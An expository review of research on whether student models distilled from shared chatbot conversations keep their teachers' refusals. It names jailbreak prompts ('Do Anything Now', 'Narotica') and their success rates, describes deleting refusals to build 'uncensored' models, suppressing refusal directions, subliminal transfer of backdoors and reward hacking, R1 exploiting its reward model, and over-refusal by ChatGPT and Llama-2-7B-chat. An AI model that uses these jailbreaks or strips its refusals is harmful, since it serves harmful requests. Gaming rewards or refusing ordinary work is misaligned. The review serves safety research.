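ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity now have sharing buttons, and researchers have collected the links. They can use these collections to check whether ShareGPT's low rate is typical of volunteered data.

Yan and colleagues' dataset, ShareChat, contains 142,808 conversations from the five services, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. They found the links mainly through the Internet Archive. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user turns and 3.2% of the models' replies. The rate for user turns ranged from 1.3% on Perplexity, which people mostly use for search, to 4.0% on Grok.

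Flagged user messages are about as common in ShareChat as in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so conversations that people chose to publish can contain as much flagged content as a full log. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations alone had a rate of 2.8%, more than 17 times the 0.16% for ShareGPT, which also collected ChatGPT conversations. The sources do not explain this difference. The ShareGPT copy that Zhao and colleagues tested may already have been partly cleaned. It was also 92% English, compared with 62% for ShareChat, and OpenAI has revised its moderation tool since 2023.

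*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat to nine services and to September 2026. Its maintainers used one language model to screen 243,997 conversations. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then gave each conversation that looked suspicious a score from 0 to 100, and the maintainers flagged those that scored 50 or more.

| Label in sharetrawl | Conversations | Share of all scored |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 14,998 | 6.15% |
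| Misinformation | 12,564 | 5.15% |
| Deception | 6,807 | 2.79% |
| Sexual content | 1,921 | 0.79% |
| Jailbreak | 1,173 | 0.48% |
| Illicit activity | 1,099 | 0.45% |
| Cyber | 483 | 0.20% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 326 | 0.13% |

A conversation can carry several labels, so the last four together cover between 0.48% of the collection, if they overlap as much as possible, and 1.26%, if they don't overlap at all. Most of the 6.15% is misinformation, which a model would often not be expected to refuse. The labels also apply to the whole conversation, so in some cases the fault may be in the model's answer to an innocent question.

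The screening seems to have missed few conversations that the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, would have flagged. When Opus scored 2,000 conversations that the first model had rejected, it flagged only one. But the maintainers warn that no human has checked either model's labels.

The 6.15% is a share of conversations, while ShareGPT's 0.16% is a share of user turns, so the two are not directly comparable. A single bad turn is enough for a long conversation to count as flagged. In *sharetrawl*, a similar pair of models flagged 2.98% of individual turns, and three other classifiers gave 1.69%, 2.79% and 4.80%, although OpenAI's tool had covered only part of the collection.

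Even if every flagged user message and every flagged reply in ShareGPT were in a different conversation, at most 1.6% of its conversations would contain flagged material. Zheng and colleagues, who counted a conversation if the tool flagged any message in it, reported 5.4% for LMSYS-Chat-1M. ShareGPT contains less flagged material than the logs, whether one counts messages or conversations.

The claim that shared conversations are harmless is therefore true of ShareGPT, judging by the moderation tool's results, but not of shared conversations in general. In the newer data, prompts about serious crimes and weapons still make up only a small share. But the 1,173 jailbreak conversations in *sharetrawl* outnumber the 256 safety examples that Kim and Kim used to teach base models to refuse most blunt requests. Whether these conversations could also teach a student model to refuse depends on how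 the models in them answered.

### Jailbreaks that worked

Conversation logs include the teacher model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues identified the seven most common jailbreak prompts in WildChat, many of them exact copies of text that circulates online. They counted an attempt as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the reply. "Do Anything Now", which the most users tried, succeeded 16% of the time, while "JailMommy" succeeded 71% of the time. The most frequent prompt, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times from only 211 users and succeeded 62% of the time.

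Across all seven prompts, users made about 9,800 attempts, and about 5,100 of them (52%) succeeded. If a developer added these attempts and the teacher's responses to the training data, a student that copied its teacher perfectly would comply with about half of them.

The true success rate could be higher or lower. Both classifiers miss harmful text, so some replies counted as refusals were probably compliant. But the classifiers might also have flagged refusals that repeated the user's obscene wording.

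What a log contains also depends on when it was collected. In April and May 2023, WildChat's replies were flagged more often than its users' messages. The pattern reversed after OpenAI updated its models on June 27. Zhao and colleagues trained a student model, WildLlama, on conversations from April 9 to July 16, so most of its examples came from before the update. It scored slightly higher than Vicuna on MT-bench, but MT-bench tests general chat quality, so the score is little evidence of whether WildLlama learned to refuse.

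In ShareChat, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies on all five services, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Some of this correlation may come from models quoting or discussing what the user wrote. Still, it suggests that a developer who selects conversations for harmful prompts will also collect a larger share of harmful answers.

### Deleted refusals

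Some curators removed refusals on purpose. In 2023 a modified copy of the Vicuna data circulated under the name "ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered", although someone had filtered it. In the discussion thread *sharegpt dataset*, winglian recommended it as a version with fewer "as an AI model" replies.

Hobbyists used similar data to train models that they called uncensored. Hartford, who made several of them, explains in *Uncensored Models* that chat models such as Vicuna and WizardLM, both trained on ChatGPT's outputs, refuse requests because their training data contain ChatGPT's refusals. Hartford therefore removed as many refusals and "biased answers" as possible from the WizardLM data and repeated the original training on the rest.

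Hartford objected to building one company's values into everyone's models and to refusals that interfere with legitimate work such as fiction. The post's example supports the second objection. Given a word puzzle in which a spy hides "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations, ChatGPT declines to assist with espionage. A filter that looks for refusals removes unnecessary refusals like this one along with the justified ones.

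The post is evidence that people who worked closely with imitation data in 2023 believed that models trained on it learned its refusals. Hartford reports that the new model was much more compliant but gives no unsafe-response rates from before and after, so the post does not show how large the effect was.

Deleting refusals affects the student differently from never collecting harmful prompts. For Alpaca, the harmful part of the split training objective had almost no weight, so the student's behaviour on harmful prompts depended mostly on its starting point. Suppose instead that a dataset contains 1,000 harmful prompts and the teacher refused 900 of them. Deleting the refusals leaves 100 harmful prompts, all with compliant answers. The harmful part of the loss still has some weight, and it now pushes the student toward compliance.

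A similar filter appears in more recent research. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 200,000 prompts from a cleaned version of LMSYS-Chat-1M and collected new answers from GPT-5-Chat. A copy of the dataset's card on AlphaNeural describes the answers as "high-quality, non-refusal responses". If that is accurate, the training data contained none of the teacher's refusals, even though the prompts came from a full log with many harmful requests.

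Their training method could make this omission more important. They train a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and they reward the student for answers that the discriminator scores highly. If the teacher never refuses in the data, any refusal must come from the student. The discriminator can then learn to give refusals low scores, which would discourage the student from refusing.

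The students were Qwen and Llama models already tuned to follow instructions, so they probably refused some harmful requests before this training and could have lost that behavior. Chi and colleagues tested answer quality, and the method worked well. Their 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 52.1 on held-out prompts from the same log, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. They did not report how it responded to harmful requests.

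### Broad and targeted imitation

Gudibande and colleagues ran the best early test of what a student model learns from shared conversations. They trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, using from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students trained on ShareGPT-Mix did no better than the base models they came from. Using a larger base model improved results on these tests, but adding more imitation data did not.

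Training on broad data lowered the larger LLaMA student's score on Natural Questions, while training on targeted questions raised it, as with the 7-billion-parameter student described earlier.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the targeted data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger base model and ChatGPT, which scored 31. Training on the much bigger ShareGPT-Mix widened the gap by 5 points.

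This supports the view that a student learns what its prompts cover, but part of the difference may come from the format of the answers. The benchmark requires an exact match with a short reference answer. ShareGPT-Mix teaches a model to write long, conversational answers, while the targeted examples matched the benchmark in format as well as topic. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational data and the tests.

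The students did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model did so 13% of the time and the student with the most data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question also used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, even when the content was wrong.

Refusing an openly harmful request is closer to style than to knowledge, so the result on factual questions may be a poor predictor of whether the student model learns to refuse. That result seems more relevant to dual-use prompts, where a safe answer requires knowledge of which details are dangerous.

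### Less toxic text is not the same as refusing

Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation made their student models' text less toxic, and they took this as evidence that a student inherits its teacher's safety guidelines. The finding seems to count against the coverage argument.

The test they used, RealToxicityPrompts, is a set of sentence openings taken from the web. The model continues each one, and a classifier called Perspective scores the continuation for rudeness, insults and similar language. A base model continues a crude opening crudely because such text usually continues that way. A student model trained on ChatGPT's answers writes in a polite, neutral voice whatever the topic. Its score can improve through tone alone, and Perspective would give a good score even to clear, polite instructions for making a bomb.

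In Lin and colleagues' tests on the Vicuna messages, Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages and 1.2% of the jailbreak attempts. A small classifier they trained on RealToxicityPrompts found 38% of the jailbreaks, compared with 84% for the same classifier trained on their own data. These tests involved users' messages, not models' replies, but they suggest that a toxicity score is a poor guide to whether a model complies with harmful requests.

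Zheng and colleagues took 50 jailbreak conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, five from each of ten models, and counted how often OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a model's reply.

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 74% |
| Vicuna-13B v1.5 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 16% |

Vicuna gave in about twice as often as the OpenAI models it was trained to imitate. It did little better than Alpaca, although ShareGPT contains a larger share of flagged prompts than Alpaca's data. With only 50 conversations, the 8-point difference between the two models could easily be chance. Because of the tool's categories, the test also covers sexual and violent content more than other harms.

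The comparison with Llama-2-13B-chat is the most informative, because this version of Vicuna started from the same base model. LMSYS trained it on shared conversations, while Meta gave its own version extensive safety training. The success rates were 66% for Vicuna and 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat. Meta's training differed in method as well as in prompts, so the missing prompts may not account for the whole gap. A drawback of Meta's training was that the smaller Llama-2-7B-chat refused nearly every time Zheng and colleagues asked it to classify toxic messages for a moderation test.

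## Two experiments that distilled on harmless prompts only

The comparison of Vicuna with Meta's chat model did not isolate the effect of missing prompts. Two later experiments each tested student models before and after distillation on harmless prompts only. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a raw student on a medical model's text answers. Budathoki and colleagues trained aligned students to match a larger model's token probabilities. Unsafe-response rates rose in both experiments, but the reasons are less clear.

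### Copying a medical model

Jahan and Sun wanted to know what an outsider could copy from a medical model just by sending it questions. They sent the teacher, Meditron-7B, 48,000 questions from public collections such as MedQA and PubMedQA, and randomly chose 25,000 of the answers as training data. They then trained the student, the base model LLaMA-3 8B, for three passes with LoRA. Training took 16 hours on one A100 chip and cost about $12 by their estimate.

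None of the questions was harmful, so the student never saw the teacher refuse one.

To test safety, the researchers wrote 50 harmful medical prompts in ten categories, including drug misuse, fake treatments and legal violations such as forging a medical licence. LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers also had Vicuna-13B write about 100 paraphrases of each seed prompt, filtered these for harmfulness, and tested the models on 5,000 of them.

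| Model | Unsafe on 50 handwritten prompts | Unsafe on 5,000 generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, untuned | 46% | 47.7% |
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B after distillation | 86% | 65.3% |

The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of the 50 prompts, and the untuned model to 23. With so few prompts, the student's true rate of unsafe answers could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the rise. The two models' labels differed on 22 prompts, so the student was unsafe on 21 that the untuned model had handled safely, and the reverse was true of only one.

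The 5,000 generated prompts add less evidence than their number suggests. That total matches 50 seeds with 100 paraphrases each, so they probably repeat the same 50 requests in different words. The student's rate rose by 18 points on these prompts, less than half the 40-point rise on the handwritten ones.

Jahan and Sun also ran an automated jailbreak search on 100 harmful requests. The resulting prompts worked on the student every time, but the paper gives no success rate for the untuned model, so it is unclear whether distillation made the student easier to jailbreak.

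### An unsafe teacher

Jahan and Sun conclude that the teacher's medical skill passed to the student but its safety did not. This assumes that Meditron was safe. They call it safety-aligned, but the paper they cite for this is about medical pretraining, and Meditron gave more unsafe answers to the handwritten prompts than the untuned LLaMA did.

The figures for Meditron also conflict. By one measure, it gave substantive answers to only 7 of the 50 handwritten prompts (14%). LLaMA Guard labelled 33 of its answers unsafe, so at least 26 were counted as both abstentions and unsafe. At least one of the two measures is probably unreliable for this model.

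If we accept the unsafe labels, the student may have partly copied an unsafe teacher. The student gave 43 unsafe answers and Meditron gave 33, and their labels differed on exactly 10 prompts, so the student was unsafe on every prompt where Meditron was. By the same reasoning, 13 of the student's 21 new failures were on prompts that Meditron also answered unsafely. The other eight were on prompts that both Meditron and the untuned model had answered safely. A perfect copy of Meditron would have answered 66% of the prompts unsafely, so copying could account for about half of the 40-point rise.

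### Lost refusals or more usable answers

The student may also have become less safe because it got better at answering questions. The untuned model gave substantive answers to 39 of the 50 prompts and the student to 47, an increase of eight, while the number of unsafe answers rose by 20. If only a substantive answer can be unsafe, at least 12 of the 20 additional unsafe answers must have come from a change in what the model wrote, not from fewer refusals.

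The results on the generated prompts suggest the same conclusion. One of LLaMA Guard's categories, specialised advice, covers instructions such as dosages and medical procedures. Unsafe answers in this category rose by 755, from 930 for the untuned model to 1,685 for the student, while unsafe answers of all kinds rose by 881. An answer can fall into several categories and the paper's counts do not fully add up, but most of the increase seems to be detailed medical advice, which a model trained on 25,000 medical answers would likely give more often.

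This category made up 52% of the student's unsafe answers. The paper gives 64%, apparently because it divides by a count of safe answers.

A small amount of data produced much of the effect. A student trained on 1,000 PubMedQA answers was unsafe on 68% of the handwritten prompts. The rate was 76% with 5,000 answers from the mixed collection, 86% with 10,000, and 84% with more than 20,000 answers to MedQA questions. Jahan and Sun argue that datasets that improve medical competence more also make the student less safe. However, the MedQA set was about 20 times larger than the PubMedQA set, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount.

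Two earlier results fit the view that learning to answer caused much of the loss of safety. Cao and colleagues' Llama, which could already answer questions and refuse harmful ones, stayed safe after training on MedQA. Hsiung and colleagues' student without safety examples could also already follow instructions, and training on Alpaca did not make it less safe. LLaMA-3 8B, by contrast, had the most to learn about answering and had very little safety training to lose.

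### How closely the student copied Meditron

The claim that skill but not safety transferred also depends on the student having learned to imitate Meditron. Jahan and Sun compared the models' answers to harmless medical questions kept out of training. They used BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word to measure how similar they are in meaning.

| Pair of models | BERTScore | Cosine similarity |
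|---|---|---|
| Student and Meditron | 0.416 | 0.348 |
| Untuned LLaMA-3 and Meditron | 0.495 | 0.320 |
| Student and untuned LLaMA-3 | 0.541 | 0.509 |

Training on Meditron's answers made the student's answers less similar to Meditron's as measured by BERTScore, but slightly more similar as measured by cosine similarity, which compares whole answers. The student's answers shared only 4% of their tokens with Meditron's. The paper's discussion reports a similarity to the teacher of 0.541, but that figure is the student's similarity to its own untuned version.

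The student had nonetheless learned its training answers very well. Its loss fell from 1.79 to 0.15, meaning it typically gave each correct token a probability of about 86%. It may have memorised those answers without learning how Meditron answers new questions. Jahan and Sun did not test whether its medical answers were correct, so the evidence that skill transferred is weak.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the missing harmful prompts. That would require a second student, trained on the same medical answers plus Meditron's answers to some harmful prompts. Adding those answers might not have helped, given Meditron's own rate of unsafe answers.

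### Matching a teacher's probabilities

Budathoki and colleagues started from models that already refused harmful prompts. The students were chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, and each learned from a larger model in the same family, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained on 11,435 examples from Dolly, the human-written dataset in which Zhao and colleagues found almost no flagged prompts.

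The students trained for eight passes with LoRA on this loss:

L(S) = (1 − α) × E[−log S(y|x)] + α × E[KL(T(·|x) || S(·|x))]

Here y is the human-written answer to the Dolly prompt x. The loss combines ordinary fine-tuning on that answer (the first term) with the standard distillation objective (the second). Budathoki and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight.

Budathoki and colleagues also varied the format of the training text. A chat model's input is normally formatted with a chat template, which adds special markers to show where each turn begins and who is speaking. They trained one version of each student with the template and another on the same examples in a plain format, with headings for the instruction and the response. They tested both versions with the chat template because people normally use these models that way.

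| Student | Test | Unsafe before | After, plain format | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on both tests. The rates also rose on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but no distilled student exceeded 11% on either.

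Matching the teacher's probabilities on harmless prompts thus did not protect the students, although the form of the loss affected the size of the damage. In one variant, Budathoki and colleagues used the reverse divergence, KL(S || T), which penalises the student for answers that the teacher would rarely give. With the chat template, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 41.3% instead of 51.4%, and Llama's on HarmBench was 26.6% instead of 39.8%. Both rates were still well above their starting points.

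The paper also reports results for students fine-tuned on Dolly without a teacher, but those figures are less consistent than the distillation results and need to be read with care. Some appear to be fractions printed as percentages, and one Gemma result is 28.7% in one table and 17.8% in another.

### Why the template matters

Both versions of each student were trained on the same prompts and human-written answers, but Gemma's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 19.2% after training in the plain format and 51.4% after training with the chat template. The lack of harmful prompts cannot explain this difference, because neither version's training data contained them.

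Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a chat model's refusals depend partly on the template's markers, and that training on thousands of harmless examples in which a helpful answer follows those markers could weaken that link. To look for signs of this, they compared the refusal direction in each model's activations before and after training, where a cosine similarity of 1 means no change. For students trained in the plain format, the similarity was between 0.97 and 0.99. For those trained with the chat template, it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama.

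They then used 40 harmful prompts to test whether adding or removing the refusal direction changed how often the students refused. Adding the original refusal direction to the plain-format students lowered the unsafe rate in all three, to zero for Gemma and Qwen. Removing the direction from the chat-template students raised Gemma's rate from 25% to 62.5% and Qwen's from 20% to 55%. Llama's rate fell when they removed the direction, but only because many of its answers stopped making sense.

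A simpler explanation is that less of what the plain-format students learned carried over to the chat format used in the tests. Gemma's instruction-following score rose from 22.4 to only 23.6 in the plain format, but to 30.2 with the template. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the plain-format Llama student was less helpful than a Llama fine-tuned in the chat format, yet less safe on HarmBench. That argument depends on the student's 29.8% on HarmBench, which looks like an outlier. Plain-format Llama students trained with two other versions of the distillation loss scored about 12.5%, close to the original model.

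When half the examples used the chat template, Gemma's instruction-following score reached 29.6, nearly as high as when all of them did. Its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 38.9%, so mixing the formats still caused most of the safety loss seen with the template throughout.

Training in the plain format also hid some of the damage. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the models without the chat template, the plain-format students were much less safe than the originals on SORRY-Bench.

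| Student, tested without the chat template | Original | Trained in plain format | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 35.2% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 19.9% | 41.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen | 44.9% | 57.7% | 54.1% |

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training without the template and then deploying the model with it. This could help a company that controls how users reach its model. But anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the template, and the model's refusals would then be much weaker.

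### Separate templates for teacher and student

In another test, Budathoki and colleagues chose the format for the teacher and the student separately. They did this for Llama and Gemma.

| Which model used the chat template | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 26.7% | 12.2% | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| Neither | 27.4% | 29.8% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
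| Teacher only | 26.4% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 12.5% |
| Student only | 28.3% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Both | 30.9% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 19.6% |

They conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but the combination of both formats seems to matter much more than either alone. Using the template only for the student raised all four rates by between 1.2 and 2.3 points, and using it only for the teacher had almost no effect. The largest losses appeared only when both models used it. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate rose by 35 points when both used the template and by 2 when only the student did.

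This result also casts some doubt on the claim that a teacher's probabilities offer no protection. Gemma's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 53.2% after fine-tuning on Dolly with the chat template and no teacher. With a teacher that was given the plain format, the rate was 18.3%, although half the loss still came from the same Dolly answers in the chat format. The teacher's probabilities may have kept the student close to its original behaviour, or the format mismatch may have prevented the student from learning much. The paper does not report how well the mismatched students followed instructions, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

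The teachers may also have been less safe than they appear. Budathoki and colleagues describe them as standard chat models but label them as fine-tuned in an appendix table. Their instruction-following scores are more consistent with fine-tuning. The Llama teacher scored 30.4 and the Gemma teacher 31.5, compared with 20.2 and 22.9 for the standard models.

Fine-tuning could have weakened the teachers' refusals before distillation began. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with the chat template, its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.1% to 46.4%. If a model like that was the teacher, the Gemma student's rate of 51.4% was close to its teacher's. This would not explain the Llama result, because the larger Llama's unsafe rate on HarmBench was only 15.7% after the same fine-tuning, far below its student's 39.8%.

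### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So neither experiment shows whether a safe teacher's harmless answers would have made the students safer. This could happen through subliminal learning, which could also pass on an unsafe teacher's habits.

In the main animal experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), the unrelated data were lists of random numbers, which the teacher continued after being told to love a particular animal, such as the owl. The student started from the same weights as the teacher. A control student trained on lists from a teacher that wasn't given the instruction.

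van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the test with 10,000 lists per student. They found a clear effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. In the most extreme case, the share of Qwen's answers that named Donald Trump rose from 0.06% to 78%. For a few animals, such as dogs and tigers, training made Qwen less likely to name the teacher's favourite.

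One of their results concerns a mild kind of refusal. Qwen normally declined to name a favourite politician 20% to 25% of the time. Students trained on lists containing only numbers, from teachers with a political favourite, declined less often. This shows that a habit of declining can weaken without any relevant examples, although declining to give an opinion is very different from refusing to help with a crime.

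Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the data. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. Refusal also depends partly on a direction in the activations, so it could plausibly pass from teacher to student in the same way.

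Researchers still disagree about how far the effect extends. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors usually helped predict text only from the model they came from, which would explain why traits seldom pass between different models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, published four months later, contradicts both papers by reporting transfer between different architectures and without LoRA. But it also found that swapping the teacher and student could change how easily a trait passed between them.

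The work by Nief and colleagues also resembles the chat-template result. Their Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% without a system prompt. When they trained with an empty system prompt, the effect depended on the chat template's markers, and training without the template removed the effect. A behavior that a student learns from harmless data can therefore depend on the text that surrounded every training example, so a test in another format may miss it.

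More serious traits can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in an agent task passed to students, though the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up.

### Harmless answers from teachers that stopped refusing

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether compliance with harmful requests can pass from a teacher model to a student through answers to harmless prompts. They suppressed refusals in two aligned chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by subtracting the refusal direction from their activations. Each altered model answered 1,000 harmless prompts. The students were unaltered copies of the same models, trained on those answers with a form of LoRA. A control student was trained on the unaltered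 model's answers.

The prompts were the same throughout, except for a few excluded because an answer was garbled. GPT-4.1 judged the answers to 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

| Strength of suppression | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
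| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

None of the training data contained harmful prompts, but the Qwen student's unsafe rate still ranged from 6% to 60%, depending on how much its teacher had been altered. Konig and colleagues measured the transfer by dividing the student's increase in unsafe rate over the control student by the teacher's increase over its unaltered version. At the strongest setting, this ratio was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. The Llama student's unsafe rate barely changed until its teacher had lost almost all of its refusals.

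These transfers may not have been subliminal, because Konig and colleagues removed garbled and repetitive answers but did not filter out changes in tone. A model with suppressed refusals might answer harmless questions more eagerly or with fewer warnings, and a student could learn that by ordinary imitation. Konig and colleagues also did not test a random direction of the same size, which would show whether any disturbance to the teacher has a similar effect. Either way, the risk for a developer is much the same, because checking the prompts and answers for harmful content would not reveal the problem.

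The control students were almost as safe as their teachers, which is the best evidence so far that training on harmless prompts need not make an aligned student less safe. However, each one trained on answers from a copy of itself, so there was little for training to change. Dolly's human-written answers differ much more from what a chat model would write.

Distillation may also make an unsafe student safer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that an aligned teacher could realign a misaligned student, even when the distillation data matched the data that had misaligned the student. The outcome depended mainly on which model was the teacher, even when a different model had written the responses. Misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment.

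A developer who copies a commercial model is unlikely to benefit much from this, because the clearest transfers are between copies of the same model and the developer cannot start from the commercial model's weights. Meditron and LLaMA-3 8B also came from different starting points, so even if Meditron had been safe, its answers to exam questions might have transferred little of that safety to LLaMA-3 8B.

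## The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Developers who copy a commercial model have to work with the prompts they can find. DeepSeek did not have this limit when it distilled its own model, R1, in January 2025. It could have sampled R1's answers to any prompt, including the harmful ones it had collected to make R1 safer.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before its final answer. DeepSeek used samples from R1's development to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason in the same way. These models performed very well for their size. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o. Researchers were still using two of the six in experiments in 2026, for example in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*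 (2026).

DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and published a revised version in Nature that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company added details about the training data and safety after reviewers commented on the paper. Most of these details are in the Nature supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

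### What the 800,000 samples covered

The supplement divides the students' training data into five domains. The last column below is calculated from the average sample length in each domain.

| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
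| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

None of the domains is safety. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones, which it identified with fixed rules or by comparison with a reference answer. A request for malware has no correct answer in this sense, so it could not have passed the filter.

Any safety examples would therefore have to be in the general data, which cover writing, factual questions, translation, role-play and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of these data from the set it had used to fine-tune an earlier chat model, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives creative writing, role-play and simple questions as examples of V3's non-reasoning data. Neither description mentions safety, but the general data could include some refusals. Any refusals would have had little weight in training if DeepSeek averaged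 the loss over tokens, because the general samples make up only 6% of the tokens.

### An unfinished teacher

DeepSeek says it generated the samples with R1, but the reasoning samples came from an earlier checkpoint. It built R1 in four steps, starting from V3's base model:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to reasoning problems.
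3. It collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from the resulting checkpoint, added about 200,000 other samples, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

The students were trained on the data from step 3. The model that wrote their reasoning samples had not yet had the harmlessness training in step 4. The answers in the reused V3 data came from an older model, V2.5, and human annotators checked them.

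For step 4, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The reward model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answers. The reinforcement learning data included 12,000 questions about harmlessness. But DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because R1 began to exploit them when trained with them for longer. If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier round of reinforcement learning, R1 was trained on at most 12,800 questions in those 400 steps, including some reasoning problems.

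DeepSeek trained the student models with supervised fine-tuning only. It explained that its main goal was to demonstrate distillation and that it was leaving reinforcement learning to other researchers. But it could have added safety examples without reinforcement learning. One R1 answer to each of the 12,000 harmlessness questions would have made the dataset only 1.5% larger.

R1 and the distilled models therefore learned from the same supervised data, and R1 then had another round of training that included safety. Testing the checkpoint from step 3 on harmful prompts would show how much that round contributed to R1's safety. DeepSeek published this checkpoint's scores on general knowledge, mathematics and code, but not on safety.

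### Five raw students and one aligned student

Five of the six distilled models started from base models: Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The sixth started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so it is the only one that can be used to test whether DeepSeek's data weakened existing safety training.

DeepSeek tested the students on mathematics, science and code, but its safety report covers R1 itself, which DeepSeek rates as moderately safe. On 1,120 of DeepSeek's own test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2%, compared with 17.6% for V3 and 22.0% for GPT-4o. When DeepSeek combined the questions with jailbreak instructions, R1's rate rose to 85.9% and V3's to 36.4%. These figures are for the models without the external filter from DeepSeek's own service, and people who download the weights don't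 get that filter.

R1 was still easy to jailbreak after its harmlessness training, so a student that copied the finished model perfectly would have been too.

### Llama 3.3 before and after distillation

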